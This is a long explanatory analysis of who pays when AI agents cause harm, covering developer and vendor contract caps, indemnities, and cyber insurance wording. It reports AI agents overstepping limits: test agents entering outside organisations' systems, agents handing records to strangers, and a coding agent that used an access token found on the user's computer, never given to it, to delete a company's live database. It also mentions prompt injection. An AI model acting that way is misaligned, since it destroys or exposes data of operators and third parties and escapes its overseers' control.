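Penalties under California's unfair competition law go to public funds. The law lets courts order a company to return money it took from people, but it does not provide damages. OpenAI took no payment from Hugging Face, so California could win the entire case without Hugging Face recovering its clean-up costs.

A public nuisance claim might produce something closer to what Delangue wanted, because a court can make a defendant pay to remove a continuing danger. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order that three companies pay into a fund for removing lead paint from older homes. California could ask for a similar fund to strengthen the defences of organisations that AI agents might attack. This would extend the lead-paint case considerably, because the hazard there was already in the houses, whereas OpenAI can stop or change its experiments.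 Hugging Face could also bring its own nuisance claim if it proved a special injury, different from the public's.

The people whose personal data the agents reached are in a similar position to Hugging Face. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and Stanciuc reports that California alleges some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The organisations that held those records may have to investigate and notify the employees, even though OpenAI caused the breach. A penalty paid to California would not reimburse the organisations or compensate the employees, who would need claims of their own.

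### Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. It blamed a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions. Those two could not have sought compensation if Anthropic had not disclosed the intrusions. A developer that expects lawsuits may have less reason to search its records so thoroughly.

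Meta disclosed a similar case and attributed it to a contractor's misconfiguration. The organisation whose systems the agents entered could try to sue the contractor, Meta or both. Meta would probably argue that businesses are not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, and the organisation would reply that Meta had failed to supervise a dangerous test. If Meta had to pay, it could try to recover the money under its contract with the contractor, an option Hugging Face did not have against OpenAI.

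## Vendor contracts: caps, disclaimers and indemnities

Unlike Hugging Face, the travel company has a contract with the business whose agent caused its loss. Its own costs come to $3 million, and it owes its customers another $2 million. It will try to recover both sums from the vendor, and the vendor will try to get the developer to reimburse it. Suppose the travel company pays the vendor $100,000 a year for the agent.

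Both claims are subject to similar clauses. The claimant first has to identify a promise that the supplier broke, then deal with terms that make the customer responsible for the agent, exclude some kinds of loss and cap total liability. The published standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are a fair guide to what either claimant would face, because all four companies sell models to vendors and finished products to deployers.

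### Finding a broken promise

In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects", but otherwise provided them "as is", meaning without a promise that they would suit the customer's purpose. Anthropic doesn't make the documentation promise in its *Commercial Terms of Service*. It warrants that it has the right to enter the contract, and supplies both the service and the model's output "as is". Anthropic's terms are closer to the norm. TermScout, a company that compares contracts, reported in 2025 that only 17% of AI vendors' contracts promised that the product would match its documentation.

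Such a promise wouldn't help the travel company much anyway. Suppliers commonly warn in their documentation that models make mistakes, so an agent that picks the wrong recipient may be working as documented. Paying for custom work may not help either. SAMexpert, a software licensing adviser, points out that agents built by Microsoft's consultants also come "as-is" by default, although a separate services agreement can change this.

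The data-processing agreement, which the GDPR requires between a controller and its processor, is usually a better place to look. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promise in theirs to protect customers' data with appropriate security measures, but a misdirected email may not break that promise. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) defines a security breach as "a breach of Anthropic's security" that exposes or destroys customers' personal data. If the agent sent the passports through the travel company's own mailbox, Anthropic could argue that its servers stayed secure and that its model only produced text.

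OpenAI (2025) uses a definition much closer to the GDPR's. It covers any breach of security affecting personal data that OpenAI, or someone acting for it, is processing. European regulators count a misdirected email as a breach of security, so a customer has a reasonable argument that the definition applies. OpenAI would probably point to another clause, in which the customer accepts responsibility for "certain configurations and design decisions". Even if the customer won this argument, OpenAI would only have to notify the customer and help with its legal obligations. Anthropic similarly promises notice within 48 hours. To recover money, the customer still has to show that the supplier's security fell short of what the supplier promised.

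### Responsibility for the agent's actions

OpenAI has the most direct wording on agents. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover its personal agents, called Dots, and "related agentic features". The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give agents, and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share". The customer must also oversee agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by reviewing what they do and write. These terms override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict.

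Microsoft makes its customers responsible for the "design, development and use" of any agent they create with its AI services, even if they start from a Microsoft template. Anthropic's commercial terms have no clause specific to agents. Their general clauses make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the output.

It is debatable how much these clauses achieve. "Responsible" could mean that the customer has no claim against the supplier for anything the agent does. It could also mean only that the customer must deal with the outside world, which would leave the supplier answerable for breaking its own promises. The travel company would argue for the narrower meaning, and courts often read ambiguous terms against the company that drafted them. (Anthropic's terms rule out that approach by treating neither side as the drafter.)

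The duty of oversight is probably a bigger problem for deployers. A company that let an agent send bulk email without approval has arguably itself broken the contract. The supplier can use this to reduce the company's claim or bring its own.

California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy does not affect these clauses, because a developer relying on them argues that the customer agreed to supervise the agent.

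### Excluded kinds of loss

Almost every technology contract excludes "indirect" or "consequential" loss, which roughly means loss that depends on the customer's particular circumstances and does not follow naturally from the breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude such loss and specifically list lost profits. Anthropic also lists lost business, revenue, goodwill and data.

Lost business is one of the largest costs in IBM's breach studies, so this exclusion matters. If $1 million of the travel company's $3 million is from cancelled and missing bookings, the company probably can't recover that part. The costs of the forensic investigation and the letters to customers are harder to classify. The travel company would call them the natural result of a leak, since the law required it to send the letters. The vendor would say they depend on how many customers the company has and where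 those customers live.

Courts have sometimes read these exclusions broadly. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), hackers broke into an email-marketing service that held a customer's list of nearly half a million addresses. The customer sued for the fall in the list's value. A federal appeals court held that this was consequential loss, which the contract excluded, even though the vendor had a duty to keep the list confidential.

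OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is more favorable to customers on this point than Anthropic's. The exclusion does not apply if OpenAI breaks its promises on security or confidentiality, or is grossly negligent. A customer who proves a security failure can therefore claim lost profits, but only up to the cap unless OpenAI was also grossly negligent.

### The cap

A liability cap limits the total that one party can recover from the other. Both OpenAI and Anthropic set it at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI has since replaced its May 2025 agreement with one dated 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the newer agreement keeps the twelve-month cap, and the exceptions the site quotes are unchanged.

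If the vendor uses this formula, the travel company can recover at most $100,000 of its $5 million loss, or 2%. If the company pays monthly and the agent leaks the passports after two months, the cap is only about $17,000, the amount it has paid so far.

The cost of notifying customers alone would exceed a cap this low, so the earlier argument over types of loss hardly matters unless the vendor's client has negotiated a much higher cap.

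Caps are lower still for products that a supplier labels as a beta or preview, and new agent features often start that way. Anthropic released "computer use", which lets its Claude models operate a desktop computer, as a public beta in October 2024. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for a beta service at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is lower. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services. Google Cloud caps its liability at $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is lower. Unless Google indicates otherwise, its data-processing terms do not apply to such products, and it tells customers not to use them for personal data. A travel company that connected a Google preview agent to its passport records would have ignored that warning, which would weaken its position with regulators as well as with Google.

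### Exceptions to the cap

OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities or the customer's unpaid bills. A breach of OpenAI's promises on security or confidentiality is not one of these exceptions. It is an exception to the separate clause that excludes certain kinds of loss, so the customer can claim more kinds of loss after such a breach, but only up to the same cap.

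Anthropic's liability cap has one exception, for indemnities. The cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, so a vendor could not avoid it by suing in tort.

Microsoft's standard customer agreement has for years had a similar structure. It caps liability at twelve months' subscription fees and lifts the cap for breaches of confidentiality, but not for anything related to customers' data. A deployer therefore can't rely on the exception after a breach of that data, when it would need it.

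### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated cause, usually a lawsuit by an outsider. It is valuable because it normally covers legal costs and is often exempt from the contract's liability cap. The indemnities that AI companies advertise cover intellectual property claims. If a publisher sues a customer for using text that infringes copyright, the AI company defends the customer and pays the damages, subject to conditions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers an indemnity for leaked personal data or for an agent's actions.

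Customers need to recheck even the copyright promises, because suppliers revise them. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that in June Microsoft removed a copyright designation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, without announcing the change.

Customers also indemnify suppliers, and these indemnities are much more relevant to a breach. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer covers third-party claims related to its own applications or content. Anthropic's customers cover claims related to their inputs, meaning whatever they or their users submit to the model, and neither company's agreement caps the customer's indemnity.

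Suppose the travel company's passengers sue only the developer, because it has the most money. Since the agent sent their passport details to the model as input and the vendor built the application, the developer can ask the vendor to defend the case and pay any damages. The developer can recover everything under the vendor's indemnity, while the vendor can recover at most a year's fees if it sues the developer over the same email.

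Anthropic's customers do not have to indemnify it to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of the law. These exceptions do not include negligence, but many courts refuse to make one company pay for another's negligence unless the indemnity clearly requires it.

Microsoft requires a particularly strong indemnity for what it calls high-risk use. The customer must cover claims without limit, even claims that Microsoft was negligent. But the indemnity applies only where a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage, so it doesn't cover an ordinary leak of records.

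### The standard terms side by side

| Supplier and date of terms | General cap | Higher cap for data breaches | What the supplier's indemnity covers | Wording relevant to agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (agreement 1 January 2026; service terms 13 November 2026) | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | None | Intellectual property | Customer is responsible for agents' actions and must oversee them |
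| Anthropic (commercial terms 17 June 2025; data-processing terms 24 February 2025) | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | None | Intellectual property | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account |
| Google Cloud (July 2026) | The greater of 12 months' fees and $500 | None | Intellectual property | Previews carry a cap of $25,000 or less and are not for personal data |
| Microsoft (August 2026) | Subscription fees for the previous 12 months | None | Intellectual property | Customer is responsible for the agents it builds |

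The date for Anthropic's commercial terms and the wording of Google's cap come from ConductAtlas. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a further revision on 15 November, which clarified its rules on the responsible use of AI. Salesforce, which sells business agents as Agentforce, has long used the same twelve-month formula in its main services agreement.

Large suppliers' standard terms differ only slightly, so a deployer cannot get much better protection by switching from one to another. TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, so smaller suppliers are unlikely to be very different.

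### What larger customers negotiate

Customers with enough money to negotiate treat standard terms as a starting point. World Commerce & Contracting, an association of contract managers, regularly finds that limits on liability are among the terms companies negotiate most.

For data breaches, the usual compromise is a "super-cap", a second, higher limit that applies only to failures of security or confidentiality. The parties may set it as a multiple of annual fees or as a fixed sum, and the choice matters a great deal when the product is cheap. A super-cap of five times the fees would give the travel company at most $500,000, leaving it with $4.5 million of the loss. A fixed super-cap of $3 million would leave it with $2 million.

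A well-advised customer also asks for the contract to list the costs that count as direct loss, such as investigation, notification, credit monitoring and, where the law allows a company to pass them on, regulatory fines. The customer also asks for "breach" to be defined to include disclosure by the agent itself. Without that definition, a $3 million super-cap for breaches of the vendor's security might not cover an email that the agent was technically able to send.

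It is hard to establish how often AI vendors agree to any of this, because companies keep signed contracts confidential. TermScout's figures describe what vendors offer, so we can learn little from them about what large customers finally sign. Public bodies are more open about their contracts. The UK government's standard contract for buying cloud services, G-Cloud, has a separate limit on a supplier's liability for failures with the buyer's data, and the parties fill in the amount. This at least shows that suppliers will accept a separate limit when the buyer writes the contract.

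Even a large customer may agree to a cap that covers little of its loss. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines, one of the world's largest airlines, cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the "single-digit millions". If they are right, Delta had agreed to a cap of less than 2% of its loss, about the same proportion as the travel company would recover on standard terms.

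### When the vendor owes more than it can recover

Suppose the vendor has 100 customers like the travel company, each paying $100,000 a year. It receives $10 million a year and pays the developer $2 million to use its model. Every contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, so the vendor can owe each customer up to $100,000, while the developer can owe the vendor up to $2 million in total.

If only the travel company suffers a breach, the developer's cap is easily large enough to cover the $100,000. But one model runs inside every customer's agent, so one bad update could cause trouble for many of them at once. If 40 customers had serious breaches:

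- the vendor would owe up to 40 × $100,000 = $4 million
- the developer would owe the vendor up to $2 million
- the vendor would bear at least $2 million itself

This gap exists even though the contract terms are ordinary. A vendor charges its customers more for its agents than it pays the developer for the model, so its total exposure to its customers is larger than the developer's exposure to the vendor.

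Negotiated terms widen the gap. With a $3 million super-cap, the travel company's breach would cost the vendor $1 million more than the developer could owe the vendor. Forty such breaches could cost the vendor up to $120 million. A vendor with $10 million in revenue would go bankrupt long before paying that much, and the super-caps would then be worth very little to the customers who negotiated them.

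To win business, a vendor may also promise more than the developer has promised it. The vendor may promise that its agent will disclose records only to the right customer, while the developer has promised, at most, that its service will match the documentation. If the model picks the wrong address, the vendor has broken its promise, but the developer may have kept its own. If so, the vendor recovers nothing from the developer, however high the developer's cap is.

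A vendor can limit its own risk by giving customers no more contractual protection than it gets from the developer, for example by passing on the developer's terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software agreements, that binds the vendor's customer to Anthropic's current commercial terms.

This clause may hurt the travel company unexpectedly. Without it, the travel company has no contract with the developer and could try to sue it in negligence, with no cap. With it, the developer could argue that the travel company has accepted its cap, which equals the fees the "customer" paid for the developer's services. The travel company paid only the vendor, so the cap, read literally, might be zero. A court could reject that reading, or hold that the developer cannot enforce a contract between two other companies, but the travel company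 would have to pay to argue the point.

### Limits on what these clauses can do

A contract binds only the companies that agreed to it. The passengers never accepted any cap, so they can claim their full loss from whichever company is legally liable to them. The clauses then affect only which company ends up paying. The law is less settled on whether a cap also restricts one firm's right under the GDPR to recover money from another.

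Courts in most places will not enforce some exclusions of liability in contracts between companies. The rules vary by jurisdiction, and the contract usually specifies which law applies. Anthropic uses Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Californian law for everyone else.

In California, section 1668 of the Civil Code prevents anyone from contracting out of responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that this also applies to clauses that only limit damages. It added that companies may still limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract. An accidental email would normally be an ordinary breach at worst, so the cap would probably be enforceable.

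Gross negligence is the more promising argument. California's courts describe it as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do, and in many American states a liability cap does not protect a grossly negligent company. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent because testing the update on a single computer would have caught the fault, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let that claim go forward. Clorox used a similar argument that year when it sued the outsourcing company Cognizant for about $380 million, alleging that Cognizant's help desk gave network passwords to a caller without checking who he was.

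If the help desk were an agent, the claim would resemble the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, in which agents gave records to strangers who had a plausible story. A vendor might be grossly negligent if it released an agent for use with confidential records without ever testing it against such requests. It probably would not be if it had tested the agent thoroughly and knew that a small error rate remained, even though the victims' loss would be the same.

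English law goes further, because courts also review exclusions of liability for ordinary negligence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses its own standard terms can rely on a cap only if the cap is reasonable. Courts consider the parties' bargaining power, their resources and whether the supplier could have insured itself. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), faulty software overstated a town's population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the cap was unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance.

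The facts are similar to the travel company's, with defective software, a large customer loss and a small cap. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001) the same court enforced a cap at the contract price because it considered experienced businesses with equal bargaining power the best judges of their own deals. A deployer would have a stronger case if it could show that every comparable vendor insisted on similar terms. British customers of Anthropic may be unable to use this argument, because the Act generally does not apply to contracts governed by foreign law unless the supplier chose that law mainly to avoid the Act.

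Under the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a company cannot rely on a term that it imposed on another business if the term limits the company's liability for gross negligence or deliberate acts. The rule covers liability for breaking "data related obligations", which plausibly includes a duty to keep customers' records secure, although courts have not yet settled how far it extends. It protects only a business that tried to negotiate the term and failed. A deployer that clicks "I agree" without objecting may therefore lose this protection, and an unanswered email asking for a higher cap could be useful evidence that it tried to negotiate.

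Transfers of data out of Europe raise another problem for caps. Companies often make these transfers lawful by signing the EU's standard contractual clauses, which make each party liable to the other for damage it causes by breaking them. The European Commission has said that a cap elsewhere in the contract may not contradict those liability rules. Anthropic's addendum gives the standard clauses priority over its commercial terms, so a European customer whose data went to the United States could argue that the twelve-month cap does not apply. Suppliers would answer that the standard clauses exist to protect individuals, and that two businesses may still divide the cost between themselves.

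The public may learn little about how these arguments fare in disputes over AI agents. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires binding arbitration, and Anthropic's terms require a single arbitrator in Dublin or San Francisco. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and do not bind later tribunals, so each deployer may have to argue the same points again.

### Are the caps fair?

Vendors argue that they cannot see or control what each customer does with an agent, including whether it can open one booking or 100,000 passport records and whether anyone checks its emails. They also argue that if they had to cover every loss, they would have to charge for it.

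In the negligence example, the expected loss is $100,000 a year for a company that gives its agent wide access and $50,000 for one that limits access. Covering the larger loss in full would double the price of a $100,000 product. A vendor that cannot tell the two companies apart would have to charge both the same, so careful customers would subsidize careless ones. One flaw could also affect all the vendor's customers in the same week, and no ordinary price increase would cover those losses.

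Customers reply that a cap leaves the expected loss in place. The travel company still faces $100,000 a year on average, and it has less information about the risk than the vendor. It can restrict an agent's access, but it cannot inspect the model's training, correct a tendency to confuse similar addresses, or stop the developer from changing the model. The vendor at least chose the model and the default settings.

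The vendors' argument is convincing against unlimited liability but much weaker as a defence of a cap equal to one year's fees, because fees have little to do with the harm an agent can cause. Two companies may pay the same $100,000 in fees even though one has connected its agent to a public list of opening hours and the other to a table of passport records. A cap based on the number and sensitivity of the records the agent can access would match the risk more closely, and the vendor could ask about both before signing.

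The parties could also set different caps for different causes. The vendor might accept a high cap for faults in its own software, default settings and model changes, while the customer bears losses from permissions it chose to grant. This follows the vendors' own reasoning that responsibility should depend on control. It would work only if the contract also gave the customer the agent's complete logs, because otherwise only the vendor could show which kind of failure had occurred.

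## Whether an ordinary cyber policy pays

If the travel company can recover no more than $100,000 from the vendor, it bears most of its $5 million loss unless an insurer pays. Cyber insurance covers an organisation's costs after a hack or a leak. Insurers wrote most of today's policies with human intruders and careless employees in mind, so whether a policy covers an agent's mistake depends on how a few old definitions apply.

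### The parts of a policy

Policies with the price and limits filled in are usually confidential, but Barton-upon-Humber Town Council, in northern England, has published its own. The council bought it through Coalition (2026), which designs cyber policies and sells them on behalf of insurers. The policy cost £177 plus tax and ran from June 2025 to June 2026. The limit, the most the insurers would normally pay in total, was £250,000. The retention, the amount the council had to pay first, was £1,000 for most kinds of loss.

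The third-party sections cover damages, legal defence and regulatory penalties. The first-party sections cover costs including forensic investigators, letters to the people affected, lost income and restoring data. Some sections have lower limits, such as £62,500 for payment fraud. A policyholder is covered only under the sections it bought. The council did not buy the section for companies that sell technology, which an agent's vendor would need.

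Each section of a cyber policy has a trigger, an event that must happen before the insurer owes anything. Exclusions remove some losses, and conditions set out what the policyholder must do. Coalition's customers must report an incident as soon as practicable after a senior executive learns of it, and they need consent before spending money on most of the response. Waiting for consent could be a problem for a company with 72 hours to notify a regulator, so Coalition consents in advance to investigators and lawyers from its own list.

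Claims by outsiders must also arrive while the policy is in force. A regulator can take years to act, as the ICO did with Advanced. Coalition therefore lets a policyholder report a likely claim early, and if the claim comes later, treats it as if it had arrived on the date of the report.

Suppose the travel company has a policy like this one, but with a $3 million limit and a $100,000 retention. It has spent $2 million on its response, lost $1 million in bookings and owes customers $2 million. The lost bookings are the hardest part to claim. Coalition covers business interruption only when computer systems stop working, and the travel company's never did. A separate section covers profit lost through bad publicity, but only after a 14-day wait and only if the publicity was the sole and direct cause. If the insurer refuses that part:

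- the covered loss is $2 million + $2 million = $4 million
- after the retention, $3.9 million remains
- the insurer pays its limit of $3 million
- the travel company bears $5 million − $3 million = $2 million

The council's policy has an extra clause giving response costs a separate limit. If the travel company's policy had the same clause, its insurer would pay the whole $3.9 million. These figures all depend on the agent's email triggering the policy.

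### An email the agent had permission to send

The first main trigger in Coalition's policy is a "security failure". The policy defines this as a failure of the security of computer systems that leads to lost or damaged data, malicious code reaching someone else's systems, a denial-of-service attack, or access or use that the policyholder did not authorise.

The travel company's insurer can argue that the company's security did not fail. The agent logged in with a credential the company had issued, opened records it had permission to open and used a mail system that worked normally. The company can reply that it never authorised anyone to use its mail system to send passports to strangers, and that good security would have prevented this. Courts may also read any ambiguity against the insurer, which wrote the policy. But unauthorised use is only one of the four results in the definition,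 and the company would also have to show that a failure of security led to it.

The second trigger, a "data breach", suits the company much better. It covers access to personal information, or its disclosure, "in a manner that is unauthorised by you including resulting from a security failure". The word "including" implies that a data breach can happen without a security failure, so the company needs to show only that it did not authorise this disclosure. Cyber insurers have long covered employees' misdirected emails under similar wording. The definition does not require a human sender, so the travel company would probably win on these terms.

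Other insurers separate the two triggers similarly. The 2026 *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* from the Professional Liability Fund, which covers lawyers in Oregon, requires a failure of computer security for a "Security Breach" but only theft, loss or unauthorised disclosure for a "Data Breach". A form from Beazley (2021), a large British cyber insurer, likewise covers breach response and liability after either event. If the travel company's policy had only a security trigger, the company could have to pay the entire $5 million itself.

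An insurer might also dispute the privacy trigger by arguing that the company authorised the disclosure when it gave the agent a mailbox and told it to handle customer enquiries. A written rule that records may go only to the customer they concern would be a good answer. PLF also requires that no partner, senior lawyer or risk manager knew of the disclosure or acquiesced in it. If a risk manager had seen test emails go to the wrong people and left the agent running, the insurer could argue that this requirement was not met.

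Coalition's policy excludes "wrongful collection", which includes sharing personal information without the knowledge and consent of the people concerned. Read literally, the exclusion would remove cover for almost every leak. A court would probably limit it to deliberate practices such as selling customer lists, because otherwise the data-breach cover would be nearly worthless.

Coalition also added an endorsement (an amendment to the standard policy) that explicitly covers AI. It extends "security failure" to include an "AI security event", defined as a "failure of security of computer systems caused by any artificial intelligence technology". The endorsement confirms that an AI can cause a security failure, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that logs in with its own password has caused one.

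### Manipulated agents and break-ins

Policyholders are in a stronger position when an outsider manipulates the agent. Coalition's endorsement lists prompt injection as an example of an AI security event. The strangers in the *Agents of Chaos* experiments asked for the emails without hiding any instructions, but Coalition's data-breach trigger does not require an attack. PLF expressly includes disclosures that result from phishing, which uses a deceptive message to obtain information. Talking an agent into handing over a mailbox is very similar.

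When an agent breaks into an unrelated organisation, two policies matter, and the victim's is fairly simple to apply. Coalition's definition of a security failure includes access that the policyholder did not authorise, whoever or whatever gained it. Under that wording, an organisation in Hugging Face's position could claim the costs of its investigation and of restoring damaged data.

The agent's operator may have more trouble collecting. Coalition covers claims against a policyholder for a failure in the security of its own systems. That includes sending malicious code to someone else's systems, but an agent that logs in with a leaked password may not send any. PLF covers information held by the policyholder, or by a third party if the policyholder is liable for that party's loss of it. "Third party" here seems to mean a supplier, although the operator could argue that it also includes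 the victim. An ordinary policy may therefore cover the operator for a leak of its own customer records but not for what its agent did to an unrelated company.

### The PocketOS deletion

The privacy trigger is less useful when an agent destroys data. PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) relays the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and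 the disruption lasted 30 hours.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explains how the command got through. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent it to Railway with the deletion request. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but this one gave access to the entire account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Deletions made on Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface (API), which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

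Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, uses the PocketOS incident to show how a cyber policy can fail to pay. There was no intruder, and the credentials were valid. He describes the backups as lost and the newest surviving copy as three months old. It looked that way at first, but Railway recovered the data from its own backups, so the remaining loss was mostly the disruption.

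PocketOS could try to argue that there was a security failure. The agent found the token in local storage, so PocketOS had apparently not given it the token for the task. That arguably made this an unauthorised use of the system. The insurer would answer that the token belonged to PocketOS and that Railway's security correctly accepted it.

If that argument failed, the result would depend on which trigger the policy requires for each cost.

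| Cost | Coalition requires | PLF requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigating a breach and notifying people | Security failure or data breach | Security breach or data breach |
| Lost income while systems are down | Security failure or systems failure | Security breach |
| Restoring data | Security failure or systems failure | Security breach |

Coalition's data-breach definition does not mention loss or destruction, so a deletion alone falls outside it. PLF's definition includes "loss", so its policy might cover legal advice and letters to the car renters. But under PLF's policy, PocketOS could not claim for restoring the database or for lost income unless it proved a security breach. Beazley also requires a security breach before it covers data recovery costs. PLF further requires that the data was regularly backed up, and it limits first-party cover to systems that the policyholder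 operates and either owns or leases, so a database on a hosting company's servers might not qualify.

Coalition's third trigger, "systems failure", fits PocketOS best. It covers unintentional or unexpected damage to computer systems that was not caused by a security failure. The policy includes hosted systems, and the 30-hour disruption was well beyond its eight-hour waiting period. The insurer's best argument against paying is that the definition excludes any "design failure" in another company's software. Crane complained publicly that Railway let a program delete live data without asking for confirmation. That is close to alleging a design failure, and an insurer could cite it against his claim. PocketOS does not seem to have said whether it had cyber insurance.

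### How insurers are changing their wording

Reuters spoke to executives and analysts in August 2026 and found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI and adding few exclusions. Claims Journal ran the story as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

MSIG's head of cyber for North America said insurers would have to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks on its own. A Beazley spokesperson said companies want broad cyber policies to cover AI risks and that Beazley was developing new coverage. Greg Eskins of the insurance broker Marsh said underwriters recognise that it is important to offer a product that covers such events.

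QBE was the most specific. Serene Davis, its global head of cyber, said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". That is reassuring for a company whose agent is manipulated through prompt injection, but less so for PocketOS, because the two sides would dispute whether a deletion by the policyholder's own agent is a conventional cyber incident. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla sells AI-specific cover and so benefits from gaps in other policies, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials.

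The story also reports that when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify the loss as a non-cyber event. That seems right for some losses. If the travel company's agent gave overly generous refunds, no data would leak and no system would fail, so few people would expect a cyber insurer to pay. The classification becomes a problem if insurers extend it to an agent that sends a file to the wrong person. They cannot do that under wording like Coalition's, which covers unauthorised disclosure regardless of cause, but they could change the definition at renewal.

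Policies that mention AI can also pay less than they appear to. Salangsang warns that a company with $5 million of cover may have a $500,000 sublimit for AI claims. With that sublimit, the travel company would bear $4.5 million of its loss even if the insurer accepted the claim.

### No public claim has tested the wording

No claim, denial or court judgment over a loss caused by an AI agent appears to be public. Any prediction about how insurers and courts will apply these definitions therefore rests on their wording and on older disputes about human hackers and employees.

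Insurers may have handled such claims without anyone noticing AI's part in them. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz, which insured half of the Barton council's policy, says that confirmed AI losses remain fairly low but that many AI losses are recorded as cyber, directors' or product liability claims. Allianz's Michael Daum calls the confirmed cases "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". This is plausible but can't be confirmed, because most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in a loss.

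In a survey by the broker Gallagher, cited in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026), one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. Those could include losses to criminals using fake video calls, so the survey is weak evidence about agents.

Poor records may be stopping some policyholders from making a claim, because they generally have to show that their loss is covered. Joani Green of the security firm S-RM warns that traditional logs may not be enough to establish what happened when an agent was involved. If PocketOS had no record of where the agent found the token, for example, it would have little evidence for its argument about unauthorised use.

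### Professional, crime and directors' policies

A company that fails to recover under its cyber policy may be able to claim under other policies. Professional liability insurance (also called errors and omissions cover) pays when a company's services fall short and a client loses money. Crime insurance covers stolen money. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it.

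These policies can overlap, and they can all fail to cover the same loss. Hinton's *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (2026) describes a grid by the analytics firm CyberCube that sets six kinds of AI event against eleven types of insurance. CyberCube left all 66 squares blank because coverage depends on each insurer's wording. Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) describes a September report in which the insurer AXA XL and S-RM named four scenarios that engage different policies. That report also doesn't specify which policy pays for each scenario, but the likely candidates are fairly clear.

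**Payment fraud using deepfakes**, which are convincing fake audio or video of real people, could fall under both crime and cyber insurance. Coalition's endorsement expressly includes deepfakes, but Barton's limit for this kind of loss is only a quarter of its general limit. In 2024 criminals used fake video calls to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, and Rosanes expects insurers and policyholders to dispute whether such a transfer was voluntary. If an AI agent pays a false invoice, the policyholder would also have to argue that a message to its agent is a message to the company, because Coalition requires a fraudulent instruction "to you or your financial institution".

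A data breach involving AI is mainly a matter for cyber insurance, but one leak can lead to claims on several insurers, each with a reason to blame another insurer's customer. The travel company would claim on its cyber policy. If it sued the vendor, the vendor would claim on its professional cover for technology companies. If the travel company's shareholders sued its directors, the directors would claim on their directors' liability policy.

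**A defective output that costs an outsider money** fits best under professional liability cover. PocketOS's rental customers might bring such a claim over the bookings they could not see. A software company can buy this cover in a cyber policy from insurers such as Coalition, but a company that uses an agent and doesn't sell technology may never have thought it needed professional liability cover.

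An outage at a major AI provider could fall under the part of a cyber policy that covers interruptions at suppliers. Coalition's definition of a systems failure excludes failures of hosted systems that extend beyond the services the policyholder receives. An insurer could refuse claims on that basis after an accidental outage that hit all of the provider's customers at once. If hackers caused the outage, the policyholder could rely on the security trigger instead.

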